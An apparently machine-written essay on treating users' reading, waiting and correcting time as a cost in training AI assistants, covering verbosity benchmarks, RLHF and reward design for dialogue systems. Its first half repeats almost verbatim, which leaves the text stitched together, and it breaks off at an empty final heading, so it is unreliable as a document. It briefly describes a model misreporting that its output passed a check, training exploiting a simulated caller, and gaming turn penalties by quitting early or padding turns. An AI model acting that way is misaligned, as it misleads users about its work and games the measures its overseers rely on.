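# Treating the user's time as a cost when training AI assistants

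## What user time is, and why ordinary training leaves it out

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers requests in ordinary language and increasingly carries out whole tasks, such as writing software or planning a trip. ChatGPT, probably the most widely used, had more than 1 billion weekly users by August 2026, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The *user time cost* of a result is the time and attention a person spends reading, writing, waiting, checking and correcting to get it. The usual training methods reward answers that people like, but don't penalize answers for taking more of the user's time. Some researchers now study whether training could include such a penalty, and whether assistants would stay as useful if it did.

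In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) asked several assistants, "What is the largest planet in our solar system?" One word is enough to answer this, and the reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, was just "Jupiter". The reply from DeepSeek-v3.2, a much newer Chinese model, was about 110 words long. It gave the planet's diameter in kilometres and miles, described its mass, composition and Great Red Spot, and named Jupiter again in the last sentence. The extra facts were correct, but the user had to spend time reading or skipping them.

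The question comes from YapBench, a set of 304 prompts chosen because a very short answer is enough. YapBench pairs each prompt with the shortest answer that is still correct and clear, then counts how many more characters each of 76 models produced. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the smallest typical surplus, at 23 characters, and the tenth-lowest was 90. Newer models tended to be slightly wordier (a correlation of 0.21 with release date), with a lot of scatter. Because the benchmark includes only prompts that call for short answers, it can't measure how much of the text in ordinary use is surplus.

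### Where the minutes go

For the planet question, nearly all of the user's time goes to reading. A larger request, such as a week's travel plan, takes time at several steps. The user writes the request, waits, perhaps answers a question or two about budget and dates, and reads a draft. They then check details, such as whether a museum is open on Mondays, and ask for corrections. Each correction means more writing, more waiting and another draft to read.

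Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, tried to measure this in recorded sessions between people and assistants. They drew on an older theory of conversation, in which speakers spend effort formulating what they say, understanding what they hear and repairing misunderstandings. Their measure adds the user's tokens to the assistant's, with the assistant's counted at half weight because people read faster than they write. (Tokens are the word fragments that language models process, each about three quarters of an English word.) They left out a separate term for repair, reasoning that repeated clarification already adds text.

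Travel-planning sessions in the top band for quality took anywhere from 854 to 60,324 tokens, a factor of about 70. Some of that gap must come from different people planning different trips, so not all of it is waste. But scoring only the finished plan treats sessions at both ends of the range as equally successful.

Token counts are a rough measure of the user's effort. Users also have to separate surplus text from what matters, and *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) argues that this filtering takes up working memory, though its experiments do not measure the effect. The evidence on questions is better. For *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), annotators compared pairs of conversations in which the assistant had asked equally many questions. The researchers had scored each conversation for attention cost, based partly on whether its questions were worth asking. Excluding ties, annotators found the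 higher-scoring conversation more tiring 75% of the time. The word count of the questions predicted their judgments 57% of the time, barely better than chance. The annotators were reading transcripts, and the pairs differed clearly in attention cost, so closer cases in real use would presumably be harder to tell apart. Still, counting questions evidently misses most of what makes them tiresome.

Checking is the hardest part of user time to observe, because it can happen away from the screen and leaves no text. Users still need to check when an assistant reports that it has checked its own work. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, reported at its highest reasoning setting that its output met a numerical requirement, but the output failed an external test. A user without such a test would have had to find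 the error by hand or been left with it. Corrections do leave text, but in the user's messages, so *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) counts the user's replies as well as examining the assistant's output.

### What 150 surplus words cost

Reading is the one component of user time with a well-established speed. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that rate, 150 unnecessary words take about 38 seconds to read. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so the same words would take them 30 to 51 seconds. People reading English as a second language are slower.

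The total time lost depends on how often people use an assistant. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users in July 2025, or about 3.7 messages per user per day. If every reply carried 150 surplus words, the average user would lose around 2 minutes and 20 seconds a day, or 14 hours a year, and 1 billion such users would together lose about 39 million hours a day. Someone who sends 40 messages in a working day would lose 25 minutes of it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

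The 150 words are an assumption, and so is the idea that people read all of them. Many will scan for the part they need. An older estimate that Brysbaert cites puts scanning at about 650 words a minute, which would cut the 38 seconds to 14. A reader who enjoys learning about the Great Red Spot also hasn't wasted that time. The sums show only the order of magnitude, which is trivial for one answer, noticeable for a heavy user, and very large across a population.

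### How developers train an assistant

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue any document but does not reliably answer requests. It learns to do that in a later stage called post-training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version of post-training that OpenAI used to build a model called InstructGPT and that became the template.

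They began with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts and the model learned to imitate them. The answers were short, averaging 38 tokens for prompts the contractors had written themselves and 88 for prompts from customers. Many of the tasks called for short answers, and the contractors may also have written less because each extra sentence took effort.

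Writing model answers is slow, so the next step used comparisons. For each prompt, contractors ranked between four and nine answers that the model had already generated. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The team used these pairs to train a *reward model*, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score, r. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, state in its standard form:

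P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. It gives an answer a 50% chance of being chosen when the scores are equal, 73% when it leads by one point, and 88% when it leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made, but it doesn't take their reasons into account. If raters tend to pick the longer of two answers, scores will tend to rise with length, whether raters pick longer answers because they are more informative or because they merely look thorough.

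Then comes *reinforcement learning*, which completes the method known as RLHF, for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The assistant writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Since the reward model is imperfect, an assistant free to chase the score could end up producing strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that training maximises, on average,

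r(x, y) − λ · KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

where x is the prompt, y the answer and λ the strength of the limit. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities that the trained model gives to its possible answers have moved from the starting model's. It is easy to mistake this for a charge on length, because the algorithm computes it token by token. But a 500-word answer adds nothing to the penalty if the starting model would have written it just as readily, while ten odd words can add a lot.

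*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, does not need a separate reward model. The developer trains the assistant directly on the preference pairs, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the reference point. DPO is easier to implement and tune, and according to the survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), it has become a standard alternative for models with openly published weights. It changes little about how training treats the user's time, because the training signal still consists of somebody's choices between answers.

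Developers can also adjust a model's behavior after training through the *system prompt*, a set of written instructions sent to the model with every request. It can include a line such as "answer briefly". Changing the prompt takes almost no effort, but it leaves the model's trained habits in place. Borisov and colleagues ran their tests without a system prompt, so their figures describe those habits and may not match what users of a finished product see.

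### Where time drops out

In InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, each episode consisted of one prompt, one answer and a score for that answer. Whatever the answer would have led to afterwards had no effect on the reward.

Suppose a user asks for a spreadsheet formula without naming the program. One assistant asks, "Excel or Google Sheets?" Another writes 300 words covering both. A rater comparing the two replies may well prefer the full one because it at least contains an answer. The user could have typed one word and received a one-line formula, but the comparison doesn't include that later exchange. If a terse reply leaves out a step and the user needs two rounds of correction, the comparison leaves out that time too. Ignoring the user's time therefore doesn't by itself produce long answers. Length depends on what raters prefer, and whether they prefer long answers has to be measured.

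Raters differ from users in other ways. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who mostly judged answers to prompts that other people had written. The paper acknowledges that a contractor may misread what the user intended. The contractors saw finished answers, so they did not have to wait for them. Reading was their job, whereas a user reads in order to get on with something else. They also did not need to run the code or send the email, which is when many errors appear. Their rating form covered overall quality, following of instructions, invented facts and several kinds of harmful content, but not reading time or the work left to the user.

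A contractor can of course mark an answer down for rambling, and some surely do. That would bring a little of the user's reading cost into the data by way of the contractor's own impatience. It is a weak channel, and it carries nothing about waiting or later corrections. (A developer who rewards an assistant for keeping conversations going would be counting the user's minutes as a benefit.)

### Computing cost, hidden reasoning and waiting

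Many current models generate a long stretch of reasoning before they answer, most of which the user never sees. *Visible length*, the amount of text the user sees, therefore differs from the amount the model generates. Hidden reasoning uses the provider's computing power, and customers who pay by the token pay for it. It takes no time to read, so it affects the user's time only by delaying the answer.

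That delay can be large. Sun and colleagues estimated its cost by dividing the number of generated tokens by the model's speed and valuing that time at the mean US wage, $33.54 an hour. On a set of software tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every reasoning setting, the highest setting cost $1.24 per task in computing charges and $4.62 with the wait included. The difference corresponds to about six minutes of waiting per task. Across the models and settings they compared on such multi-step tasks, waiting made up between 58% and 98% of the total cost.

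The estimate assumes that the user does nothing else while waiting. Many people start a task and do something else, so they lose less time than estimated, though the model leaves out the time and effort of switching back and forth. The estimate also ignores queueing and the time the assistant spends running tools, both of which would raise it. I would not rely on the exact percentages.

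## What user time is, and why ordinary training leaves it out

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers requests in ordinary language and increasingly carries out whole tasks, such as writing software or planning a trip. ChatGPT, probably the most widely used, had more than 1 billion weekly users by August 2026, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The *user time cost* of a result is the time and attention a person spends reading, writing, waiting, checking and correcting to get it. The usual training methods reward answers that people like but don't penalize the use of this time. Some researchers now study whether training could include such a penalty, and whether assistants would stay as useful if it did.

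One word answers the question "What is the largest planet in our solar system?" *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) reports how several assistants responded to it. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, replied "Jupiter". DeepSeek-v3.2, a much newer Chinese model, replied with about 110 words that covered the planet's diameter in kilometres and miles, its mass, its composition and the Great Red Spot, and named Jupiter again in the last sentence. The extra facts were correct, but the person asking still had to read or skip them.

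YapBench is a set of 304 prompts chosen because a very short answer is enough. For each prompt, the team wrote the shortest answer that was still correct and clear, then counted how many extra characters each of 76 models produced. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the smallest typical surplus, 23 characters, and the tenth-tersest model had 90. Newer models tended to be slightly wordier, with a lot of scatter (the correlation with release date was 0.21). Because the prompts were all chosen to suit short answers, these figures don't show how much of the text in ordinary use is surplus.

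### Where the minutes go

With the planet question, the user spends nearly all the time reading. A larger request, such as a week's travel plan, also takes time to write, wait for, check and correct. The user may answer a question or two about budget and dates before the draft arrives, then reads it and checks details such as whether a museum is open on Mondays. Each correction means more writing, more waiting and another draft to read.

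Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, tried to measure this in recorded sessions between people and assistants. They drew on an older theory of conversation, in which speakers spend effort on formulating what they say, understanding what they hear and repairing misunderstandings. Their measure adds the user's tokens to half of the assistant's tokens. (Tokens are the word fragments that language models process, each about three quarters of an English word.) The assistant's text gets half weight because people read faster than they write. They did not include a separate term for repair, reasoning that repeated clarification already adds text.

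Travel-planning sessions in the top band for quality took anywhere from 854 to 60,324 tokens, a factor of about 70. Some of that gap must come from different people planning different trips, so not all of it is waste. But scoring only the finished plan treats sessions at both ends of that range as equally successful.

Token counts are only a rough measure of the user's effort, because the user also has to sort surplus text from what matters. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) argues as background that this filtering takes up working memory, but it did not measure the effect. There is better evidence on questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) scored conversations for attention cost, partly by whether the assistant's questions were worth asking. Annotators compared pairs of conversations in which the assistant had asked equally many questions. In 75% of the answers that were not ties, they found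 the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring. The word count of the questions predicted these judgments barely better than chance, at 57%. The annotators were reading transcripts, and the pairs had a clear gap in attention cost, so closer cases in real use would presumably be harder to tell apart. Still, counting questions evidently misses much of what makes them tiresome.

Checking is the hardest part of user time to observe, because it can happen away from the screen and leaves no text. Users still need to check an assistant's work even when it reports having done so itself. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, reported at its highest reasoning setting that its output met a numerical requirement, but an external test rejected the output. A user without such a test would have had to find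 the error by hand or accept the flawed output. Corrections, unlike checking, show up in the user's messages, which is why *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) counts the user's replies as well as examining the assistant's output.

### What 150 surplus words cost

Reading is the only component of user time with a well-established speed. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that rate, 150 surplus words take about 38 seconds to read. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so the same words would take them 30 to 51 seconds. People reading English as a second language are slower.

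The total time lost depends on how often people use an assistant. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users in July 2025, or about 3.7 messages per user per day. If every reply carried 150 surplus words, the average user would lose around 2 minutes and 20 seconds a day, or 14 hours a year. Someone who sends 40 messages in a working day would lose 25 minutes. At the average rate, 1 billion users would together lose about 39 million hours every day. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

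Both the 150 words and the idea that people read all of them are assumptions. Many people will scan for the part they need. Brysbaert cites an older estimate that people scan at about 650 words a minute, which would cut the 38 seconds to 14. A reader who enjoys learning about the Great Red Spot also hasn't wasted that time. The calculations show only the order of magnitude, which is trivial for one answer, noticeable for a heavy user, and enormous across a population.

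### How developers train an assistant

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next token over a very large amount of text. The resulting model can continue any document but has no particular tendency to answer requests. It acquires that tendency in a later stage, called post-training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of post-training that became the template, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT.

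Training began with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which contractors wrote good answers to prompts and the model learned to imitate them. The training set had about 13,000 prompts. The human answers were short, averaging 38 tokens for prompts the contractors had written themselves and 88 for prompts from customers. Many of those tasks called for short outputs anyway, but the answers may also have been short because each extra sentence took the contractors more effort to write.

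Writing model answers is slow, so the next step used comparisons. For each prompt, contractors ranked between four and nine answers that the model had already generated. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The team used these pairs to train a *reward model*, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score, r. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, state in its standard form:

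P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. It gives 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when one answer leads by one point, and 88% when it leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made, but it doesn't use their reasons. If raters tend to pick the longer of two answers, scores will tend to rise with length, whether raters pick it because it is more informative or because it only looks thorough.

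Then comes *reinforcement learning*, which completes the method known as RLHF, for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The assistant writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Since the reward model is imperfect, unlimited training against it could end in strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that training maximises, on average,

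r(x, y) − λ · KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

where x is the prompt, y the answer and λ the strength of the limit. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities that the trained model gives to its possible answers have moved from the starting model's. It is easy to mistake this for a charge on length, because the algorithm computes it token by token. But a 500-word answer adds nothing to the penalty if the starting model would have written it just as readily, while ten odd words can add a lot.

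*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, trains the assistant directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, using the starting model as the reference point. DPO is easier to implement and tune, and according to the survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) it has become a standard alternative for models with openly published weights. It changes little for the user's time, since the training signal still consists of somebody's choices between answers.

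Developers can also adjust a model's behavior after training through the *system prompt*, a set of written instructions sent to the model with every request. It can include a line such as "answer briefly". The prompt is easy to change, but it leaves the trained habits in place. Borisov and colleagues ran their tests without a system prompt, so their figures reflect those habits and may not match what users of a finished product see.

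### Where time drops out

In the InstructGPT set-up, each reinforcement learning episode ended after the model had answered one prompt and received a score for the answer. Whatever the answer would have caused next had no effect on the reward.

Suppose a user asks for a spreadsheet formula without naming the program. One assistant asks, "Excel or Google Sheets?" Another writes 300 words covering both. A rater who sees the two replies side by side may well prefer the longer one because it at least contains an answer. The comparison leaves out the next exchange, in which the user could have typed one word and received a one-line answer. Similarly, if a terse reply omits a step and the user needs two rounds of correction, the rating doesn't count that time either. Ignoring the user's time therefore doesn't by itself produce long answers. Length depends on what raters prefer, and one has to measure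 whether they prefer long answers.

Raters differ from users in other ways. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who mostly judged answers to prompts that other people had written. The researchers acknowledge that a contractor may misread what the user intended. The contractors saw finished answers, so they did not have to wait for them. Reading was their job, whereas users read in order to get on with something else. The contractors also did not need to run the code or send the email, which is when many errors appear. Their rating form covered overall quality, following of instructions, invented facts and several kinds of harmful content, but had no field for reading time or for the work left to the user.

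A contractor can of course mark an answer down for rambling, and some surely do. That would bring a little of the user's reading cost into the data by way of the contractor's own impatience. It is a weak channel, and it carries nothing about waiting or later corrections. (A developer who rewards an assistant for keeping conversations going would be counting the user's minutes as a benefit.)

### Computing cost, hidden reasoning and waiting

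Many current models generate a long stretch of reasoning before they answer, and the user never sees most of it. *Visible length*, the amount of text the user sees, therefore differs from the amount the model generates. Hidden reasoning uses the provider's computing power, and customers who are billed by the token pay for it. It adds to the user's waiting time but not to their reading time.

Sun and colleagues estimated the cost of that delay by dividing the number of generated tokens by the model's speed and valuing the resulting time at the mean US wage, $33.54 an hour. On a set of software tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every reasoning setting, computing charges at the highest setting they tested were $1.24 per task, and about six minutes of waiting raised the total to $4.62. Across the models and settings they compared on multi-step tasks of this kind, waiting made up between 58% and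 98% of the total cost.

The exact percentages don't deserve much weight. The estimate assumes that the user does nothing else while waiting. Many people start a task and do something else, so they lose less time than the estimate implies, though switching back and forth also takes time that the calculation leaves out. The estimate also omits queueing and the time the assistant spends running tools, which would raise it.

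A change can reduce waiting by a larger percentage than it reduces the computing bill. In one comparison, the same team ran GPT-5.6-terra, a sibling model, at its lowest reasoning setting and retried at the highest only when the first attempt failed an external test. Compared with always using the highest setting, this cut the computing bill by 4.8% and the combined cost of computing and waiting by 19.5%. The bill also covers text that the model re-reads at every step, while the estimate of waiting depends only on text it generates.

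More reasoning can also save the user time later, because the user has fewer mistakes to correct. GPT-5.6-sol solved 76% of a set of command-line tasks at its low reasoning setting and 85% at its high one, though 82% at the setting above that. A training method that shortens everything the model generates might therefore reduce the time users spend waiting but increase the time they spend correcting mistakes. The many results on shorter hidden reasoning concern computation and waiting time, and do not show how much users have to read.

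We need evidence on whether ordinary training lengthens what users must read and do, and whether training can shorten that work at equal quality. Singhal and colleagues found that RLHF often makes outputs longer, but output length is only part of the user's work. The equal-quality condition matters because the shortest conversation is not always the best one. Imai and colleagues found that when people used an assistant to write up related research, sessions with more interaction tended to end in better text, with a rank correlation of 0.55.

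## Theory: how to write the user's time into an objective

A developer who wants to penalize an assistant for using the user's time has to decide how much quality a minute is worth. Engineers faced this choice in the 1990s, when they built telephone systems that answered spoken requests for information such as train times. These systems often misheard callers, and in 2013 Young, Gašić and colleagues still put word error rates at 15% to 30% in many real settings, such as cars and public spaces (*POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*). A system could guard against errors by confirming every detail, but that took up the caller's time.

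### Letting satisfaction set the weights

Danieli and Gerbino compared two train timetable systems in 1995. When a caller asked to go from Torino to Milano, the first system asked a yes-or-no question to check what it had heard. The second put its guess into the next question, so if it misheard Torino as Merano, it asked when the caller wanted to leave from Merano and relied on the caller to object. The first system completed more tasks, but its conversations were about twice as long. Danieli and Gerbino had no way to tell whether the higher completion rate mattered more than the extra length.

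In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed using callers' own satisfaction to decide. Their formula subtracts the costs of a conversation from its success:

Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

Each c is a cost, such as elapsed time, the number of utterances, or the number used to repair misunderstandings. N converts a quantity into standard deviations above or below its average, so that seconds and utterances fit on one scale. Callers rate how satisfied they were, and a linear regression finds the weights α and w that best predict their ratings.

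The success measure, κ, compares the details exchanged in the conversation (the cities, the time of day, the train) with the correct ones and adjusts for lucky guesses:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of details that match, and P(E) is the share expected to match by chance. If 79.5% match and 7.9% would match by chance, κ is 0.78.

To show the method at work, Walker and colleagues invented results for 16 users, eight per system. The cautious system had a higher average κ, 0.83 against 0.66. But its conversations contained 27 repair utterances on average against 10, and its users were less satisfied. The regression gave

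Performance = 0.40 · N(κ) − 0.78 · N(repairs)

so a standard deviation of repair work counted for about twice as much as a standard deviation of task success. The quicker system came out ahead, 0.44 to −0.44, though with so few users the difference was only a trend (p < .07). The total number of utterances dropped out of the equation, partly because it rose and fell almost in step with repairs. None of this is evidence about real callers, since the data were made up.

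Walker and colleagues warned against reusing weights from one task or system in another. They also pointed out that κ does not rise when a system finds a better solution. A system that asks two more questions to find an express train incurs a penalty for them but gets the same κ as one that offers the slow train.

### A fixed charge per turn

PARADISE scores conversations after they have ended. Other researchers, including Levin and Pieraccini in 1997, treated dialogue as a reinforcement learning problem. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, describe the typical reward as a small penalty for every turn and a large bonus for success. Their own system, which told callers about some 150 restaurants in Cambridge, used

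reward = 20 × success − number of turns

where success is 1 or 0. A call that succeeds in 6 turns earns 14 points, and one that fails in 6 turns earns −6. A success that takes 26 turns also earns −6, so the formula treats it as no better than a quick failure. Put another way, an extra turn is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (2017) used the same formula to compare training methods, with a limit of 25 turns.

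The designer picks the 20, whereas PARADISE would estimate the corresponding weight from ratings. Designers can also penalize more than the number of turns. One objective in the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides *Dialogue Systems* has separate weights for the time of the interaction, the number of database records retrieved and the penalty for presenting them.

By the time of Young and colleagues' review, many researchers modelled these conversations as *partially observable Markov decision processes*, or POMDPs. The system can't observe what the caller wants, so it keeps a probability for each possibility and updates them after every utterance. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward over the rest of the call. A confirmation lowers the reward by one point now, but it can still be the best choice if it makes failure less likely later. InstructGPT's training could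 not include this trade-off, because each episode ended after one answer.

The reward also depends on someone deciding whether the call succeeded. Su and colleagues give the example of a paid test user who was supposed to get a restaurant's phone number and address but asked only for the number. The user considered the call a success even though it failed by the task description. Outside a test there is no task description, so the system has to ask the user, which takes more of the user's time. Su and colleagues therefore trained a second model to predict success, and questioned the user only when that model was unsure.

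Training could take around 100,000 conversations, far more than most teams could hold with real callers, so researchers wrote programs to simulate callers. Young and colleagues warn that the training process is very good at exploiting inconsistencies in such a program. A system could score highly with the simulated caller used in training and then do poorly in field trials.

### When to act, ask or stay silent

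*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) considers software that can offer help without being asked. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft Research prototype that read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. LookOut could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

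The right choice depends on that probability, p, and on how good or bad each outcome would be for the user. For acting,

expected utility = p × (utility of acting when the user wants help) + (1 − p) × (utility of acting when the user does not)

and the same sum applies to asking and to staying silent. The system picks whichever comes out highest. Horvitz put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. These values are made up for illustration:

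| | User wants help | User does not want help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Stay silent | 0.4 | 1.0 |

With these numbers, staying silent is best when p is below 43%, asking is best between 43% and 78%, and acting is best above 78%. Asking is best in the middle range because it only mildly annoys a user who doesn't want help and only slightly delays one who does.

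The thresholds depend on the user's situation. The system should need more confidence before it acts when someone is deep in another task, because unwanted action then does more harm. Silence does more harm when a hurried user needs help. If the value of silence in that case falls from 0.4 to 0.2, asking becomes worthwhile at a 33% chance that the user needs help, instead of 43%. Horvitz also found that people wanted more time with longer emails before LookOut stepped in, and he built that delay into the system.

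### What a question is worth

LookOut needed to ask only whether the user wanted its help. An assistant planning a trip or drawing a picture could ask hundreds of questions, and it needs some way to choose among them. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, start from a standard quantity in decision theory, the *value of information*:

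V(a | h) = E_o [ max_y E[U(y) | h, a, o] ] − max_y E[U(y) | h]

Here h is the conversation so far, a is a possible question, o is the user's answer, y is the result the assistant produces, and U(y) is how much the user values that result. The first term is the value the assistant can expect after hearing the answer, averaged over the answers the user might give. The second is the value it can expect if it does its best with what it already knows. The difference between the two is the value of asking the question.

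Suppose a user asks for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the wood probably matters more than the food. A question has no value if the assistant would draw the same picture whatever the user answered, even if it is very uncertain what the answer would be.

V is never negative, because an assistant that reasons perfectly can always ignore an answer that doesn't help. By this formula alone, the assistant might as well keep asking as long as any answer could help even slightly. The user's time must therefore be counted as a separate cost, and a question is worth asking only when V exceeds that cost. Pranav M R and colleagues account for the user's time by limiting how many questions the user will answer. They also note that valuing questions one at a time can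 miss the value of a question that is useful mainly because its answer makes a good second question possible.

### Whose effort counts

Psychologists who study conversation have a related principle, *least collaborative effort*, which Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs proposed in 1986. As Imai and colleagues explain it, people in conversation try to minimise their combined effort, not just their own. A speaker will add a few words so that the listener has less to work out. Imai and colleagues based their token count on Clark and Brennan's 1991 division of this effort into formulating, receiving and repairing.

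The principle needs adjusting when one party is a program. Adding up both parties' efforts makes sense for two colleagues, because both are giving up their time. An assistant's work uses computing power, which someone pays for, but it doesn't use up anyone's patience. An objective can therefore penalize the effort the user spends formulating, receiving and repairing messages, and treat computing as an ordinary expense. It will often be worthwhile for the assistant to reread a long document to avoid asking the user about it.

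Imai and colleagues worry about the opposite trade, in which an assistant seems helpful while the user does most of the clarifying. In the sessions they studied, the more productive assistants tended to probe and clarify early, and their users put less effort into repairs. This is a correlation, and easier requests may explain some of it, but it fits the idea that taking a little of the user's time at the start can save more later.

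### A price per minute

The general form of all these objectives is

reward = task value − λ × user time

where λ (lambda) is the price of the user's time. If task value is in dollars and time is in minutes, λ is in dollars per minute. At the mean US wage, which Sun and colleagues used for waiting time, λ would be about 56 cents a minute. In the restaurant system λ was one twentieth of a success per turn. Modern versions can be much cheaper: in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, a conversation that uses its whole allowance of turns and text loses 0.01 from a task score that runs from 0 to 1.

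A developer may find it more natural to set a limit, such as an average of five minutes per task, and maximize value within it. This is largely the same problem, with λ equal to the extra value per minute that a slightly looser limit would bring.

In the simplest case, the user ends up with the same result whether the assistant answers immediately or asks a question first, and only the time spent differs. Suppose an answer takes 2 minutes to read. If the assistant has misread the request, the user needs another 3 minutes to explain the problem and read a new answer. Asking a question first takes the user half a minute and removes the risk of a misreading.

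- Answering at once takes 2 + 3p minutes on average, where p is the chance of misreading the request.
- Asking first takes 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 minutes.

At a 40% risk, answering at once takes 3.2 minutes on average, so asking is better. At a 10% risk it takes 2.3 minutes, so answering is better. The two options take the same time on average when 3p = 0.5, where the risk p is about 17%.

λ cancels out of this comparison because both sides consist only of minutes. It matters again if some users don't notice the mistake or give up instead of correcting it, since the result is then worse as well as slower. If the question would catch only half of the misreadings, the threshold for asking first rises from 17% to 33%. If instead the user has gone off to do something else and needs another 2 minutes to come back and work out what the assistant is asking, the question takes 2.5 minutes in all and the threshold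 rises to about 83%.

An assistant trained on whole conversations with this reward wouldn't need to calculate p explicitly. Conversations with needless questions or wrong guesses would score lower, so training would make both less common.

### Ways around the charge

A high λ rewards giving up early. Suppose that after 5 turns the restaurant system has a 30% chance of succeeding if it carries on for 8 more. Carrying on would earn 6 points on average (30% of 20) and lose 8 for the extra turns, so the system scores higher by ending the call. If a success were worth 60 points, carrying on would earn 18 on average, and the system should persist.

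If 20 points is right, the caller is better off stopping, and the formula is working as intended. But it leaves out the time the caller spends finding somewhere to eat after the call ends. If finding a restaurant some other way takes 15 minutes, the caller loses that time as well as the 5 turns. A reward that leaves it out understates how much of the caller's time is lost by quitting. For a chat assistant, the equivalent of quitting is a short reply advising the user to consult the documentation.

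Counting turns also ignores how long each turn takes. If the penalty is one point per turn, a 1,000-word reply gets the same penalty as a 10-word reply, though it takes about four minutes to read. An assistant could put eight questions in one message, or cover every possible interpretation of a request at such length that the user never needs to write back. Both would lower the turn count but could easily take more of the user's time.

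An objective that counts only turns can reward an assistant for using fewer but longer ones. This mattered less in older systems. Su and colleagues' system chose among 20 kinds of action and filled in a template to produce each sentence, so it could do little to lengthen a turn. A language model has no such limit, so *Collaborative Theory of Mind* counts the length of the user's and the assistant's messages as well as the number of turns. An assistant could still save words by leaving out explanations, and the user would then spend longer working out what it meant.

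### Time people want to spend

The formula counts every minute as a loss, but people don't always see it that way. Someone practising Spanish with an assistant wants the conversation to go on. A student who gets the solution straight away saves ten minutes but may learn nothing.

The formula can account for learning if task value includes it. The assistant would be rewarded for how well the student solves similar problems a week later, and the minutes would still count as a cost. This seems right, because a student who could learn the same material in 20 minutes or 40 would usually choose 20. In practice, minutes are easy to record, but a test a week later is expensive to run and most users won't take one. If a developer counts the minutes but leaves out the learning, training will produce a tutor that gives students the answers.

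Using an assistant for company is harder to fit into the objective. A person who chats with it in the evening because they enjoy it isn't trying to get a result in less time, so λ should be about zero for them. A negative λ would reward the assistant for every extra minute, whether the user was enjoying the conversation or had meant to stop half an hour ago and found it hard to leave. These two cases look the same in a log. Setting λ to zero at least gives the assistant no reason to prolong the conversation in either case.

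### Who sets the price

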